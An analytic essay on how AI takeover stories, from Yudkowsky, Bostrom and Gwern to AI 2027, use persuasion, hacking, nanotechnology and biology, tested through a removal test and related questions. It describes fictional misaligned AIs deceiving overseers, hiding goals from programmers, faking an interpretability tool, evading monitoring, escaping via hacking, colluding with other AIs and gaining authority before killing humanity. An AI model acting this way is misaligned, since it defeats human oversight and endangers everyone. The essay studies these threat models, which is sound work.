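# Why recent AI takeover stories rely more on persuasion than on nanotechnology or hacking

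## Takeover stories and how to measure what persuasion does in them

A takeover story is a concrete narrative of how a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, gains control over humanity. Researchers and essayists have written such stories since at least the 2000s, as fiction, as illustrations of an argument or as forecasts. In some of the best-known older ones, the AI relies on microscopic machines, on proteins that a laboratory mixes to order without knowing their purpose, or on break-ins to computer systems. Several prominent stories written from 2024 to 2026 focus more on an AI that wins the trust of executives, officials and the public. How big that change is depends partly on what one counts as persuasion, and partly on how one weighs persuasion against the other elements of a plot.

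Detailed stories are rarer than the amount of discussion suggests. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched 130 works for accounts of people losing control of AI. This category is broader than takeover and includes, for example, an AI temporarily shutting down critical infrastructure. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it described the events in detail or carefully argued how an AI could cause the outcome. They found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost.

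### Who writes them, and what for

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that runs mostly month by month and has two endings. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen (jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*). He added that every extra claim makes a scenario less likely, and that the chance of events happening exactly as written is extremely small. His co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*).

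Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to illustrate arguments made elsewhere in the book. They chose the scenario because it was plausible and easy to write, as they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* on the book's companion site. They expect any particular detail to be wrong.

Other writers use takeover stories to warn officials or help them prepare. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a policy paper on whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a short "hypothetical takeover story" for that reason. The paper treats the means of takeover as very uncertain and moves quickly to the stage before takeover, when AI research speeds up and a company could still stop.

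So a planner can leave the means vague, but a sceptical reader needs the details, because one implausible step makes the whole plot improbable. Suppose a plot has four steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the previous ones have. The whole plot then has about a 41% chance. If one step instead relies on a technology that the reader gives a 5% chance of working, the plot's chance falls below 3%, even though the other three steps are unchanged.

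*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and concludes that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. That judgement matters politically because it helps decide which risks regulators attend to. The reviewers also complain that hardly any of the papers discuss the material and institutional conditions an AI would depend on. A rubric in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) similarly rates stories higher if they show what the AI did, how humans acted on it and what harm followed, and lower if they leave the mechanism vague. Persuasion belongs to the second of these steps, how humans acted on what the AI did.

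Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this gives too much importance to the particular path. If nearly all paths lead to the same outcome, refuting one of them does little to refute the overall argument. That is a fair reply, but it depends on the claim that nearly all paths do lead there, which a single story can't establish.

### Four means of takeover

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether by honest argument, flattery or deception. An AI might use it to obtain money, computing power, permissions or a say in decisions. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an AI system gains trust and influence inside its company, then persuades officials there to deploy it more widely.

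Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In some proposals, the machines are diamondoid, meaning they are made of stiff, densely bonded structures like diamond. In a takeover plot, an AI can use them as a weapon or to build its own industry without human workers.

An AI can hack into computer systems to get money, commit sabotage or escape by copying itself to computers that its developer does not control. In *AI 2027*, safety staff find that a system called Agent-2 could probably hack into servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection, though they do not know whether it would want to.

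Biological weapons are the fourth means. A plot that uses them needs a harmful agent and a way to make and spread it, so it usually also needs people or a laboratory. As evidence that AI can help design weapons in general, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites researchers who repurposed a drug-development system to design toxins.

Few stories use only one of these mechanisms. Stix and colleagues sorted their 12 concrete scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, which often cascaded and were very hard to separate consistently. Anyone who tries to label each story as either hacking or persuasion will have the same problem.

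The speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, also matters. In the faster ending of *AI 2027*, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives nine months after the first superhuman programmer. A slow takeoff gives companies and governments years to get used to AI advice. The 2022 paper also allows for this slower route, in which institutions gradually give up control in the name of efficiency. It contrasts this with Yudkowsky's early scenarios, in which a few systems rapidly invent technologies much more powerful than anything humans have.

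### Persuasion, superpersuasion, deception and reliance

People use the word "persuasion" for several things that put very different demands on an AI.

Ordinary persuasion is what lobbyists, managers and salespeople do every day. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 does what any competent political aide could have done when it mentions to a politician that a certain senator is interested in an issue and might support the politician's agenda if they worked with her.

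Superpersuasion is persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans. An AI that could talk a hostile guard into opening a vault in one conversation would have it. A superpersuasive AI need not be able to convince everyone of everything. Different salespeople succeed with different customers, and an AI that combined all their talents would outsell each of them but still fail with some people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, according to a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

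Measured results have come somewhat closer to the definition. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes an experiment that compared AI with 18 canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. After each conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised 10.8 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did. The result is hard to dismiss because the canvassers were professionals and their firm knew the cause well. But giving part of a pound to a children's charity is a small request, and the experiment doesn't show how the same system would do with an executive who has strong reasons to refuse.

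Deception means causing someone to believe something false. It can be a form of persuasion, but an AI can deceive without being especially eloquent. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026) describes a scenario in which a busy politician's AI falsely tells her that her longtime adviser is undermining her. A think-tank report supports the claim, as do some letters from constituents that the AI fabricated. When she asks for the case against the claim, the AI shows her the weakest arguments available. She believes the lie mainly because the AI has been right so often before.

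Reliance is people's habit of acting on an AI's advice and their difficulty in working without it. In *AI 2027*, senior officials come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be like working without a laptop while also losing their best friend. They reach that point by using a very good tool for hours a day, without anyone having to argue them into it.

People disagree about whether relying on an AI should count as being persuaded by it. In the comments under the LessWrong post, its author conceded that the persuasion might not need to be that good, since much of it would work through the trust an AI earns by being useful and through its control over what people see. A commenter replied that the argument then hardly depended on persuasive ability at all, and that "temptation to defer" would be a better name for the problem. The commenter's term is better. A company worried about a persuasive AI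 might limit conversations with it, but that would do nothing about an AI whose accurate spreadsheets everyone has stopped checking.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please its user at the expense of accuracy, can contribute to any of these. Agent-3, an earlier system in *AI 2027*, repeats the median opinion of news sources and educated elites on political questions, unless it knows the user disagrees, in which case it agrees with the user. A model can flatter people like this without any plan and still make them fonder of it as an adviser than they should be.

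### Four questions to ask of a plot

Counting the words about persuasion is a poor way to measure its share of a story, though it is the easiest. *AI 2027* has a whole boxed passage on superpersuasion explaining that the plot doesn't use it, while the grant of autonomy that lets Agent-5 out of its narrow role takes up a single sentence. Style also distorts the count. Conversations and committee meetings make good scenes, so they can get more words than a technical breakthrough, and Alexander rewrote the *AI 2027* draft several times to make it more engaging.

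It is more useful to ask what persuasion does for the AI, and four questions cover most of it.

The removal test checks whether a plot still reaches takeover when one capability is reduced to an ordinary human level and everything else stays the same. *AI 2027 as sci fi* takes a similar approach, reading the AI 2027 scenario as science fiction to find its "load-bearing assumptions". For persuasion, a sensible human level is that of a competent professional, such as a corporate lobbyist.

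Cutting persuasion to a human level in this test still leaves a great deal of it in the story, while cutting nanotechnology to a human level removes it entirely, because nobody can build molecular machines of the proposed kind. The test also leaves reliance unchanged, because reliance is a fact about the people in the story and not a capability of the AI. A plot that works without superpersuasion could therefore still collapse if everyone in it were a little more suspicious. A story that fails the test doesn't show that takeover is impossible, since an AI might have other routes that the author left out.

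**Who is persuaded?** The AI might persuade one dupe who doesn't know what he is helping with, insiders at the AI company, national leaders, or the public. It is easy to believe that an AI could find one dupe among billions of people. A writer has more to explain if the AI persuades leaders, because they have advisers and rivals who will tell them they are making a mistake.

An AI can persuade people to do a single task for it or to give it lasting authority, such as the right to spend money or command troops. Lasting authority lets it act repeatedly without asking each time.

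**How many later steps depend on it?** The count should include only later steps that need the persuaded people to *stay* persuaded, because almost everything in a plot depends on what came before. If those people could change their minds the next morning without affecting the plot, the count is zero. It is also zero if the AI gains authority but never uses it again, which is why this question is separate from the previous one.

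### The questions applied to an invented plot

Suppose that a freight company uses a misaligned AI to run its purchasing.

1. The AI breaks into the company's servers and copies itself to rented computers abroad.
2. It persuades the chief executive to let it sign contracts without human approval.
3. Over several months it uses this authority to equip laboratories, where it develops a pathogen that no human biologist could have designed.
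4. It releases the pathogen. Governments with most of their staff ill hand it the running of ports, power stations and police, because nothing else still works.

By the removal test, the superhuman ability this story needs is in biology. Step 1 would still work with human-level hacking, because human hackers break into company servers. Step 2 would also work at a human level, because chief executives give signing authority to ordinary managers who have saved them money. But if the AI were only as good at biology as humans are, then on the plot's own terms there would be no such pathogen and no emergency.

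Persuasion still matters a good deal. The AI persuades the head of a company and gains lasting authority. Step 3 depends on his staying persuaded, since he could revoke that authority at any point during those months. By step 4, his opinion no longer matters. The governments in step 4 are an example of reliance, and the AI doesn't need to argue its case to them.

Changing only step 2 changes the answers. In one variant, the AI talks a clerk into approving a single shipment that contains all the equipment it needs. In another, it uses one broadcast to persuade a hostile parliament and public to put it in charge of the country's laboratories and emergency services, and they must keep trusting it through both remaining steps.

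| Question | Clerk approves one shipment | Chief executive grants signing authority | Broadcast wins over parliament and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plot survive with persuasion at a human level? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who is persuaded? | One dupe | A company's leader | National leaders and the public |
| What does persuasion buy? | A single errand | Lasting authority | Lasting authority |
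| How many later steps need them to stay persuaded? | None | One | Two |

The removal test gives the same answer for the first two versions, yet persuasion matters much more in the second. A clerk who has doubts the next day could still raise the alarm but can no longer stop the delivery, whereas a chief executive who has doubts can end the plot by withdrawing a permission. No formula combines the four answers, and readers will sometimes disagree about them. For example, someone who thinks no board would let its chief executive give software unlimited signing authority will mark the middle version as a failure too.

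## Earlier stories: nanotechnology, mail-order proteins and hacking

Like the freight company's AI, the AI in the best-known of the older takeover stories needs little more from people than one task, done by someone who doesn't know what it is for. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, which gives it about 19,000 years of thinking time in a week. Anything that depended on human hands would be extremely slow by comparison, so the AI would look for a way to act on the physical world at closer to its own speed, which Yudkowsky called "rapid infrastructure". Yudkowsky argued that molecular nanotechnology would qualify because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which the machines could build copies of themselves.

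### The laboratory that doesn't know

The AI gets its nanotechnology in five steps.

1. It solves the protein folding problem well enough to write DNA sequences for proteins that will do particular jobs together.
2. It emails the sequences to online laboratories that make such molecules to order and send them out by courier.
3. It finds someone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them.
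4. The mixed proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. The crude machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. But he wrote that the AI might pay for a faster courier, or find a method he wasn't clever enough to think of. He compared the AI to an intruder who combines several small weaknesses in a computer system to gain complete control, trying another path whenever one fails. Once it had nanotechnology, the AI would "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion", because it could rearrange matter directly, including the matter people are made of.

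Step 1 has held up best. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. When Yudkowsky first told the story, critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict those shapes without planet-sized computers. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, later built a system called AlphaFold to predict them. Fortune (2021) reported that AlphaFold easily beat the other teams in a 2018 prediction contest, but was still far less accurate than X-ray crystallography, a laboratory method. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 did so well that the contest's organisers declared the prediction problem essentially solved.

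So the critics were wrong about that step, or at least about the size of computer it needed. But the plot also requires the reverse of prediction. The AI has to design proteins for particular jobs, and several of them must assemble themselves into a working machine. AlphaFold 2's success in the contest doesn't show that anyone can do that.

Only step 3 requires persuasion, and not much. The laboratory staff need no persuading, because they see an ordinary order from an ordinary customer. The person who mixes the vials might need a convincing cover story, but might equally just want the money. The AI can also choose whom to approach. If only one stranger in a thousand would agree to mix vials for a fee, an AI that writes to 5,000 strangers still has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who agrees.

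Being more persuasive would help the AI stay hidden, because it could contact fewer people. If one stranger in 10,000 raises an alarm that somebody takes seriously, an AI that writes to 5,000 strangers has a roughly 39% chance of being exposed. An AI that could win over one stranger in ten would only need to write to about 50, which would lower the chance to about half a percent. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this trade-off, and his plot doesn't depend on it, but it is the only real advantage a persuasive AI would have over one that just had money.

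In another telling, Yudkowsky leaves out the helper. The laboratory sends back the proteins and the superintelligence mixes them, but he doesn't say who does the physical work. The rest of the plot is the same.

Yudkowsky expected AI to be superhumanly good at persuasion, although his plot doesn't depend on it. In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that the word "intelligence" makes people imagine something good at chess or abstract mathematics, but not "superhumanly persuasive" or far better than humans at manipulating social situations. He also warned against correcting the picture by swapping Einstein for Bismarck, since the gap between any two humans is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. A story's plot may therefore not show whether its writer believes in superpersuasion, which is easy to overlook when comparing older stories with newer ones.

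By the removal test, this plot depends on superhuman molecular engineering. An AI with ordinary persuasive ability could still find someone to dupe, but with ordinary engineering ability it would produce only useless protein, because no human knows how to carry out steps 4 and 5. The person it dupes runs a single errand and doesn't have to stay convinced afterward, although he must leave the beaker alone while the speaker is on.

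### Diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound

Yudkowsky told the story again in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The laboratory step is nearly the same. The AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that ships back proteins, and "bribes/persuades" someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker.

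He says much more this time about what happens afterwards. The first machines build "diamondoid bacteria", tiny devices that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They might join into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world. They enter people's bloodstreams and hide there until a timer runs out, and then everybody on Earth dies within the same second.

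Yudkowsky introduces this passage as his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone, though readers have often taken it as a forecast. It is a lower bound because, if a human can already see one way to do it, a far more capable AI could do it that way or find a better one. He uses the model to support a more general claim, that such an intelligence would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power, independently of human infrastructure, if it had any reasonable channel through which to affect the world.

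An amateur chess player who spots a forced win in five moves has shown that a grandmaster could win from the same position, though perhaps with different moves. If the amateur has made a mistake, the grandmaster might still win, but the analysis no longer shows it. Yudkowsky's lower bound likewise depends on diamondoid machines being feasible, which critics dispute.

Later in the essay, he considers what a safe AI would have to do. He thinks that someone with a safe, powerful AI would need to use it to prevent others from building a dangerous one, and his usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI systems run. He adds that he doesn't advocate this and that it mildly overestimates how powerful the AI would have to be. In both cases the example indicates a level of capability, and he would be content for readers to substitute another at the same level.

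The essay also briefly describes other routes to disaster. An AI might have permission to build a nanosystem, in which case it wouldn't need to trick anyone. It might hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Or it might be smart enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery", which would make any two-way channel to them dangerous. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky writes that if a much smarter AI can produce outputs that humans look at, that alone is probably enough for it to get out of human control.

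So he thought persuasion would work, but he chose nanotechnology as his concrete example because, he says, there was already "pretty detailed analysis" of what it could physically achieve at a minimum. An engineer can at least try to calculate how strong a material is or how fast a machine could copy itself, but nobody has a similar way to calculate what a superintelligence could persuade a general to do. A writer who wants a lower bound therefore has a reason to choose a physical technology, even if he believes manipulation would be just as effective.

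The answers to the four questions are the same as for the 2008 version, because the additions all come after the beaker step. By then the AI no longer uses people and only targets them.

### Preparing in secret

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a takeover in more general terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He first lists six "superpowers", areas in which an AI might far exceed humans: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He then outlines how an AI with these abilities could take over.

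At first the AI depends on human programmers to improve it. As it gets better at AI research, it takes over most of that work, and its abilities rise explosively until it is strongly superintelligent. It then secretly works out a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals, possibly hiding those goals from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. Once it is strong enough that it no longer benefits from hiding, it acts openly. Bostrom suggests that it might begin by wiping out humanity with a weapon it has already put in place. If the weapon could copy itself, as nanotechnology or an engineered organism might, the AI would need only a microscopic amount to start with.

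During the secret phase of Bostrom's scenario, the AI can use social manipulation to get its programmers to connect it to the internet, if they have kept it offline. Later, it can persuade people to do physical tasks for it. But Bostrom gives alternatives to persuasion in both cases. The AI could hack its way out of confinement, and it could take control of automated laboratories or pay people for their services.

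The removal test works poorly on a plot like this because the AI has two ways to escape. If either persuasion or hacking drops to a human level, it can use the other. Testing one ability at a time therefore makes each look unnecessary, even though an AI with neither might never leave its machine. Technological research is harder to replace. Without it, the AI has no new weapon and would have to fall back on a different kind of plot.

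Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence could hijack political processes, bias the information people receive, manipulate financial markets or break into existing weapons. He remarks that these methods might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own infrastructure at the molecular scale, where it wouldn't have to wait for people to think and act. He doesn't treat them as difficult.

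Hiding its goals is a separate matter from charming a gatekeeper. The AI has to keep deceiving its programmers for the whole of the secret phase. That makes them more important than the person with the beaker, who could realise his mistake a day later without changing anything. Even so, the programmers only have to leave the AI running, and don't have to admire it, follow its advice or give it new powers.

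Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom relies little on the particular weapon. He writes that one can conclude, "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt", that it would probably reshape the world to suit its goals if it had no intellectual equals and people hadn't prepared effective safety measures. The strike only illustrates that conclusion, so a reader who finds the weapon absurd can substitute another, though the substitute may need much more help from people.

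### A takeover through computers

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story from 2022, the AI takes over mostly by breaking into computers. Its author, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, wanted to imagine a very fast takeoff using only known kinds of neural networks and the known effects of making them larger. The story's headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", but humanity has lost control after about a week.

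A researcher at a fictional technology company starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. The experiment trains a system on a huge range of tasks and rewards it for doing well. Overnight, the system becomes able to think about its own situation and realises that it could earn far more reward by seizing control of the computer that issues it. It has also read old internet discussions about a misaligned AI called Clippy, and it begins to suspect that it is Clippy. Its suspicion grows because each step it takes towards behaving like Clippy gives it more evidence that it is Clippy.

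Clippy escapes through a badly written website it was using for practice. The researcher is asleep, and the alarms meant to detect the copying don't go off. Clippy then steals several hundred million dollars by exploiting a flaw in a new cryptocurrency and rents computers for $50 million an hour. It uses them to find a flaw in widely used software and spreads to about a billion devices. By the end of the week it has trained a much more capable successor, and by Gwern's arithmetic it has used about nine times as much computing power as humanity has ever put into its largest AI runs.

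Clippy considers working with people, either by setting up an outsourcing company or by trading on the stock market, but that would take time, and it loses reward with every moment of delay. Gwern compares efficient cooperation with humans to fitting wheels to a horse, which works for a while but not as well as a car.

The story still involves a fair amount of persuasion. Clippy has to convince sales representatives to rent it so many computers, so it makes video calls with a computer-generated face and chats about the other company's office furniture. Nobody is suspicious because everyone has worked remotely for years. Clippy deceives these companies to get cloud computing, much as the AI in the earlier story deceives a laboratory to get proteins. A competent human fraudster could make the same calls, but not thousands at once.

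Clippy later manipulates people on a much larger scale. When security researchers start examining the infected devices, copies of Clippy attack them on social media and forge offensive posts that get them fired. The copies then start radicalising everyone they can reach. One copy can send a reply every second, so it can keep more than 3,600 people busy if each waits about an hour for an answer. Clippy also builds a model of each president from everything they have said online, and uses it to find the message most likely to extract a password or make them paranoid.

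This gives Clippy control on a large scale, but Gwern describes that control as relatively weak. Clippy nudges people rather than commanding them, to keep them quarrelling while the real work goes on elsewhere. The researcher himself loses most of a day to an argument about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal.

To apply the removal test here, we have to decide what "human level" means. A spiteful teenager could write any one of Clippy's posts, and only the quantity is superhuman. If the test allows Clippy unlimited human-quality messages, little changes. If it limits Clippy to what a large human propaganda team could produce, the security researchers might work out what is going on two days earlier and start shutting down parts of the internet before the successor is ready. The takeover would probably still succeed, because when people do impose a shutdown in the story,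 it causes a global recession, fails to cut off most of the networks and leaves Clippy better off overall.

The same ambiguity affects hacking. Clippy's first break-in is deliberately ordinary, and human researchers also find serious flaws in widely used software. But no human team could steal a fortune, infect a billion devices and redesign AI training in the same week, so the hacking in this story is superhuman mostly in its speed.

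One national laboratory does notice the danger. It has a very large AI of its own, which its builders have broken into small parts whose messages humans can read and check. The AI concludes that somebody should push the emergency button immediately. The managers who receive this advice have no authority to push it, so they order a second run to rule out a false alarm and begin auditing the results. While they are still checking, Clippy sends drones to destroy the machine. The managers had trustworthy advice and lost because they followed procedure instead of acting on it. The scene contrasts sharply with *AI 2027*, in which officials can't bear to part with Agent-5.

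Nanomachines appear only near the end, when Clippy's successors use them to wipe out humanity. Gwern hints that the successors had other options, including the world's nuclear arsenals. Nanotechnology, at least as a weapon, is therefore easier to remove from this story than from Yudkowsky's.

### Why these AIs need people only briefly

The table treats Yudkowsky's two versions as one, since they differ only after the proteins have done their work.

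| Question | Yudkowsky's mail-order proteins | Bostrom's secret preparation | Gwern's computer takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plot survive with persuasion at a human level? | Yes | Yes, because hacking or money can replace it | Probably |
| Who is persuaded? | One dupe | The AI's programmers, perhaps some helpers | Sales staff and much of the online public |
| What does persuasion buy? | A single errand | Internet access, labour and time | Errands and a few days of distraction |
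| How many later steps need them to stay persuaded? | None | One, the secret preparation | One at most, training the successor |

No one in these stories gives the AI lasting authority, such as a company budget or a regular role advising a minister. There is little reliance either, apart from the general dependence on the internet that makes the shutdown in Gwern's story so painful. This is because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Gwern all assume that the AI's rise is too fast or too well hidden for people to respond, and that afterwards it can manage without them. This wasn't true of the whole period, since other older stories did make persuasion central.

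The idea of a fast rise is older than any of these plots. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) traces it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". If this process takes days or weeks, nobody has time to become reliant on the AI.

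Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he also had a practical reason for concentrating on them. Plans for an AI that improves slowly could fail catastrophically if it improved fast, whereas preparing for fast improvement should leave people better off even if improvement turned out to be slow. This argument is convincing for the preparation he had in mind, making sure the first such AI was friendly, but less so for other precautions. Keeping an AI off the internet might stop it from emailing a laboratory, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive from reading the AI's advice on an isolated computer and trusting it too much.

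In the same chapter, Yudkowsky does describe people handing power to AIs, but in a hopeful, easy scenario where human institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that they can later take back. He also warns that researchers may wrongly believe their AI to be friendly. In his takeover plot, though, that mistake does its damage when they build the AI and let it run, and they don't need to keep making it afterwards.

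An AI could become superintelligent overnight and still need people to run the power stations and factories that supply its electricity, spare parts and new chips. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's stories, nanotechnology removes that need, since machines that build other machines can replace the whole workforce. In Gwern's story, Clippy's successors start manufacturing hardware to their own design shortly after they come online, but Gwern doesn't explain who operates the factories.

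Suppose the AI rises just as fast, but molecular nanotechnology is impossible and building enough ordinary robots takes ten years. If the AI attacked humanity early, it would also damage its own electricity supply. It would have to keep engineers, miners and officials working for it for those ten years by paying them, threatening them or persuading them that its plans would benefit them.

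## Persuasion in the stories of 2024 to 2026

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which humanity loses, the AI also has to wait for its robots, though for a little over two and a half years instead of ten. Agent-5 starts work inside its company in November 2027, and its successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Until the robots can run an economy by themselves, people have to build the factories, supply the materials and leave the AI switched on. Most of the ending is about how Agent-5 gets them to do this.

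### How Agent-5 wins over the committee

One of the most important decisions in the plot comes before Agent-5 exists. In autumn 2027, safety researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging their work. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Humans make all the arguments in this debate, and the one about China would be just as strong if Agent-4 had no social skills.

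Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 reads the company's email and internal messages, and works out what sort of evidence would alarm the committee and what would reassure it. Alarming evidence never appears, while reassuring evidence appears quickly and looks very professional. In an example from Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, Agent-5 builds a tool that supposedly shows people what an AI is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless.

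Copies of Agent-5 also show the committee what it could do with more freedom. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf and help the military win the race against China. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy in all these areas. The monitoring system stays in place, but Agent-5 designed much of it. AI 2027 notes that this persuasion isn't particularly difficult, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad had happened since.

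### From adviser to ruler

In December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5. It joins video calls as a charismatic avatar and does the work of an excellent employee at 100 times the speed. Some officials refuse to use it, either on principle or because they dislike new technology. Agent-5 is always gracious about them and doesn't need to change their minds because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain, rivals who use it outperform and outcompete them.

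Competition of this kind can make a government reliant on an AI even if many of its officials are immune to persuasion. Suppose 50 of 100 senior officials refuse to use Agent-5, and each year 40% of the remaining refusers lose their jobs to people who use it. After two years only 18 refusers are left, although no one has changed their mind.

By this point Agent-5 could plausibly seize power in an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down. It holds off because it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, while a failed coup could stop it permanently. In the meantime it mostly follows the rules. It trades favours and slants its advice, and might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

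The public gets access to Agent-5 only in 2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to release) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that this safety case is true, but it doesn't cover what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative.

Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises to supply weapons that can resist them. Chinese AIs have secretly agreed with Agent-5 to support each other against the humans, and they make the same argument about America in Beijing. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones, where very high pay attracts workers who lost jobs elsewhere, and Agent-5 tells them exactly how to build robot factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million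 robots a month.

In 2029 the two sides' AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The governments believe it will serve all of humanity, but it serves the two misaligned AIs. In early 2030 Consensus-1 still gets permission before expanding into land where people live. A few months later it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

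Consensus-1 uses biological weapons to kill people, not to gain control. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humans. If Consensus-1 were only as good at biology as humans are, it would still have its drones and robots, but the killing would be slower and people would see it coming.

Molecular nanotechnology has no part in the takeover. The closest thing to it is in a boxed passage about how fast a robot economy could grow, which includes the possibility of something like an engineered alga that covers the oceans in two months. The economy in the plot grows much more slowly. It would take about a year to double without human trade, which is why the AI needs human cooperation for so long.

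### The "Superpersuasion" box

The December 2027 section of "AI 2027" includes a box headed "Superpersuasion". "AI 2027" does not claim that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything, because that sounds far-fetched. The box considers whether an AI could get someone to betray their country just by typing text to them, and answers "Well, maybe!" The scenario leaves this out of its plot because it isn't certain that even a superintelligence could do it to a typical individual.

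Kokotajlo and Lifland support the "maybe" with the AI-box game, in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk the other into letting it out. They find it amazing that the second player ever loses, since that player only has to refuse. They also point to a series of games in which the AI player sometimes won and sometimes lost. These games are weak evidence about how a general would behave, because a volunteer who gives in hasn't actually released anything.

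*AI 2027* depicts ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. Agent-5 has several advantages that have little to do with eloquence. Its advice is better than anyone else's and arrives sooner. Many important people already believe a plausible account of why they should trust it, so it only has to keep producing evidence for that account and against the alternatives. They also have many other worries, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

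The authors then claim that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as "a typical corporate lobbyist". They think it probably underestimates superhuman persuasion, since Agent-5 is much better at these skills than the best humans and the plot makes no real use of this.

In effect, they have applied the removal test to their own plot, and their answer mostly holds up. A human lobbyist with a record of excellent results could probably get more freedom from a committee frightened of China. Arms companies have long sold weapons by describing the enemy's weapons. High pay brings workers to the factories. The peace deal would be harder for a lobbyist, because two hostile governments have to accept the same replacement system, but by then both governments depend on AIs to tell them what the replacement will do.

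The fake thought-reading tool is a harder case because no lobbyist could build it. Its success depends on Agent-5's skill at AI research, and the committee trusts it because it passed its tests, so the authors can reasonably attribute it to engineering. But someone who counts every way of creating a false belief as persuasion would say that the plot needs a superhuman persuader here. The number of copies also raises the same problem as it did with Clippy. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, so it can spend hours a day with every senior official at once, which a typical lobbyist can't do.

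If "AI 2027" is right about the lobbyist, the plot requires trust but not superpersuasion. A slightly more suspicious committee could have decided differently even if Agent-4 and Agent-5 had the same abilities. If two of the six members who voted to continue had switched sides, the worried researchers would have won by the same margin.

The plot also depends on Agent-5 being extraordinarily useful. If its advice were only as good as a competent human aide's, officials might find it convenient, but losing it wouldn't feel disabling, and colleagues who refused to use it wouldn't fall behind. Agent-5 wins people over through its superhuman ability to do their work. This makes the problem harder to guard against, because people normally judge an adviser by whether the advice works, and Agent-5's advice does work for as long as it needs the people it advises.

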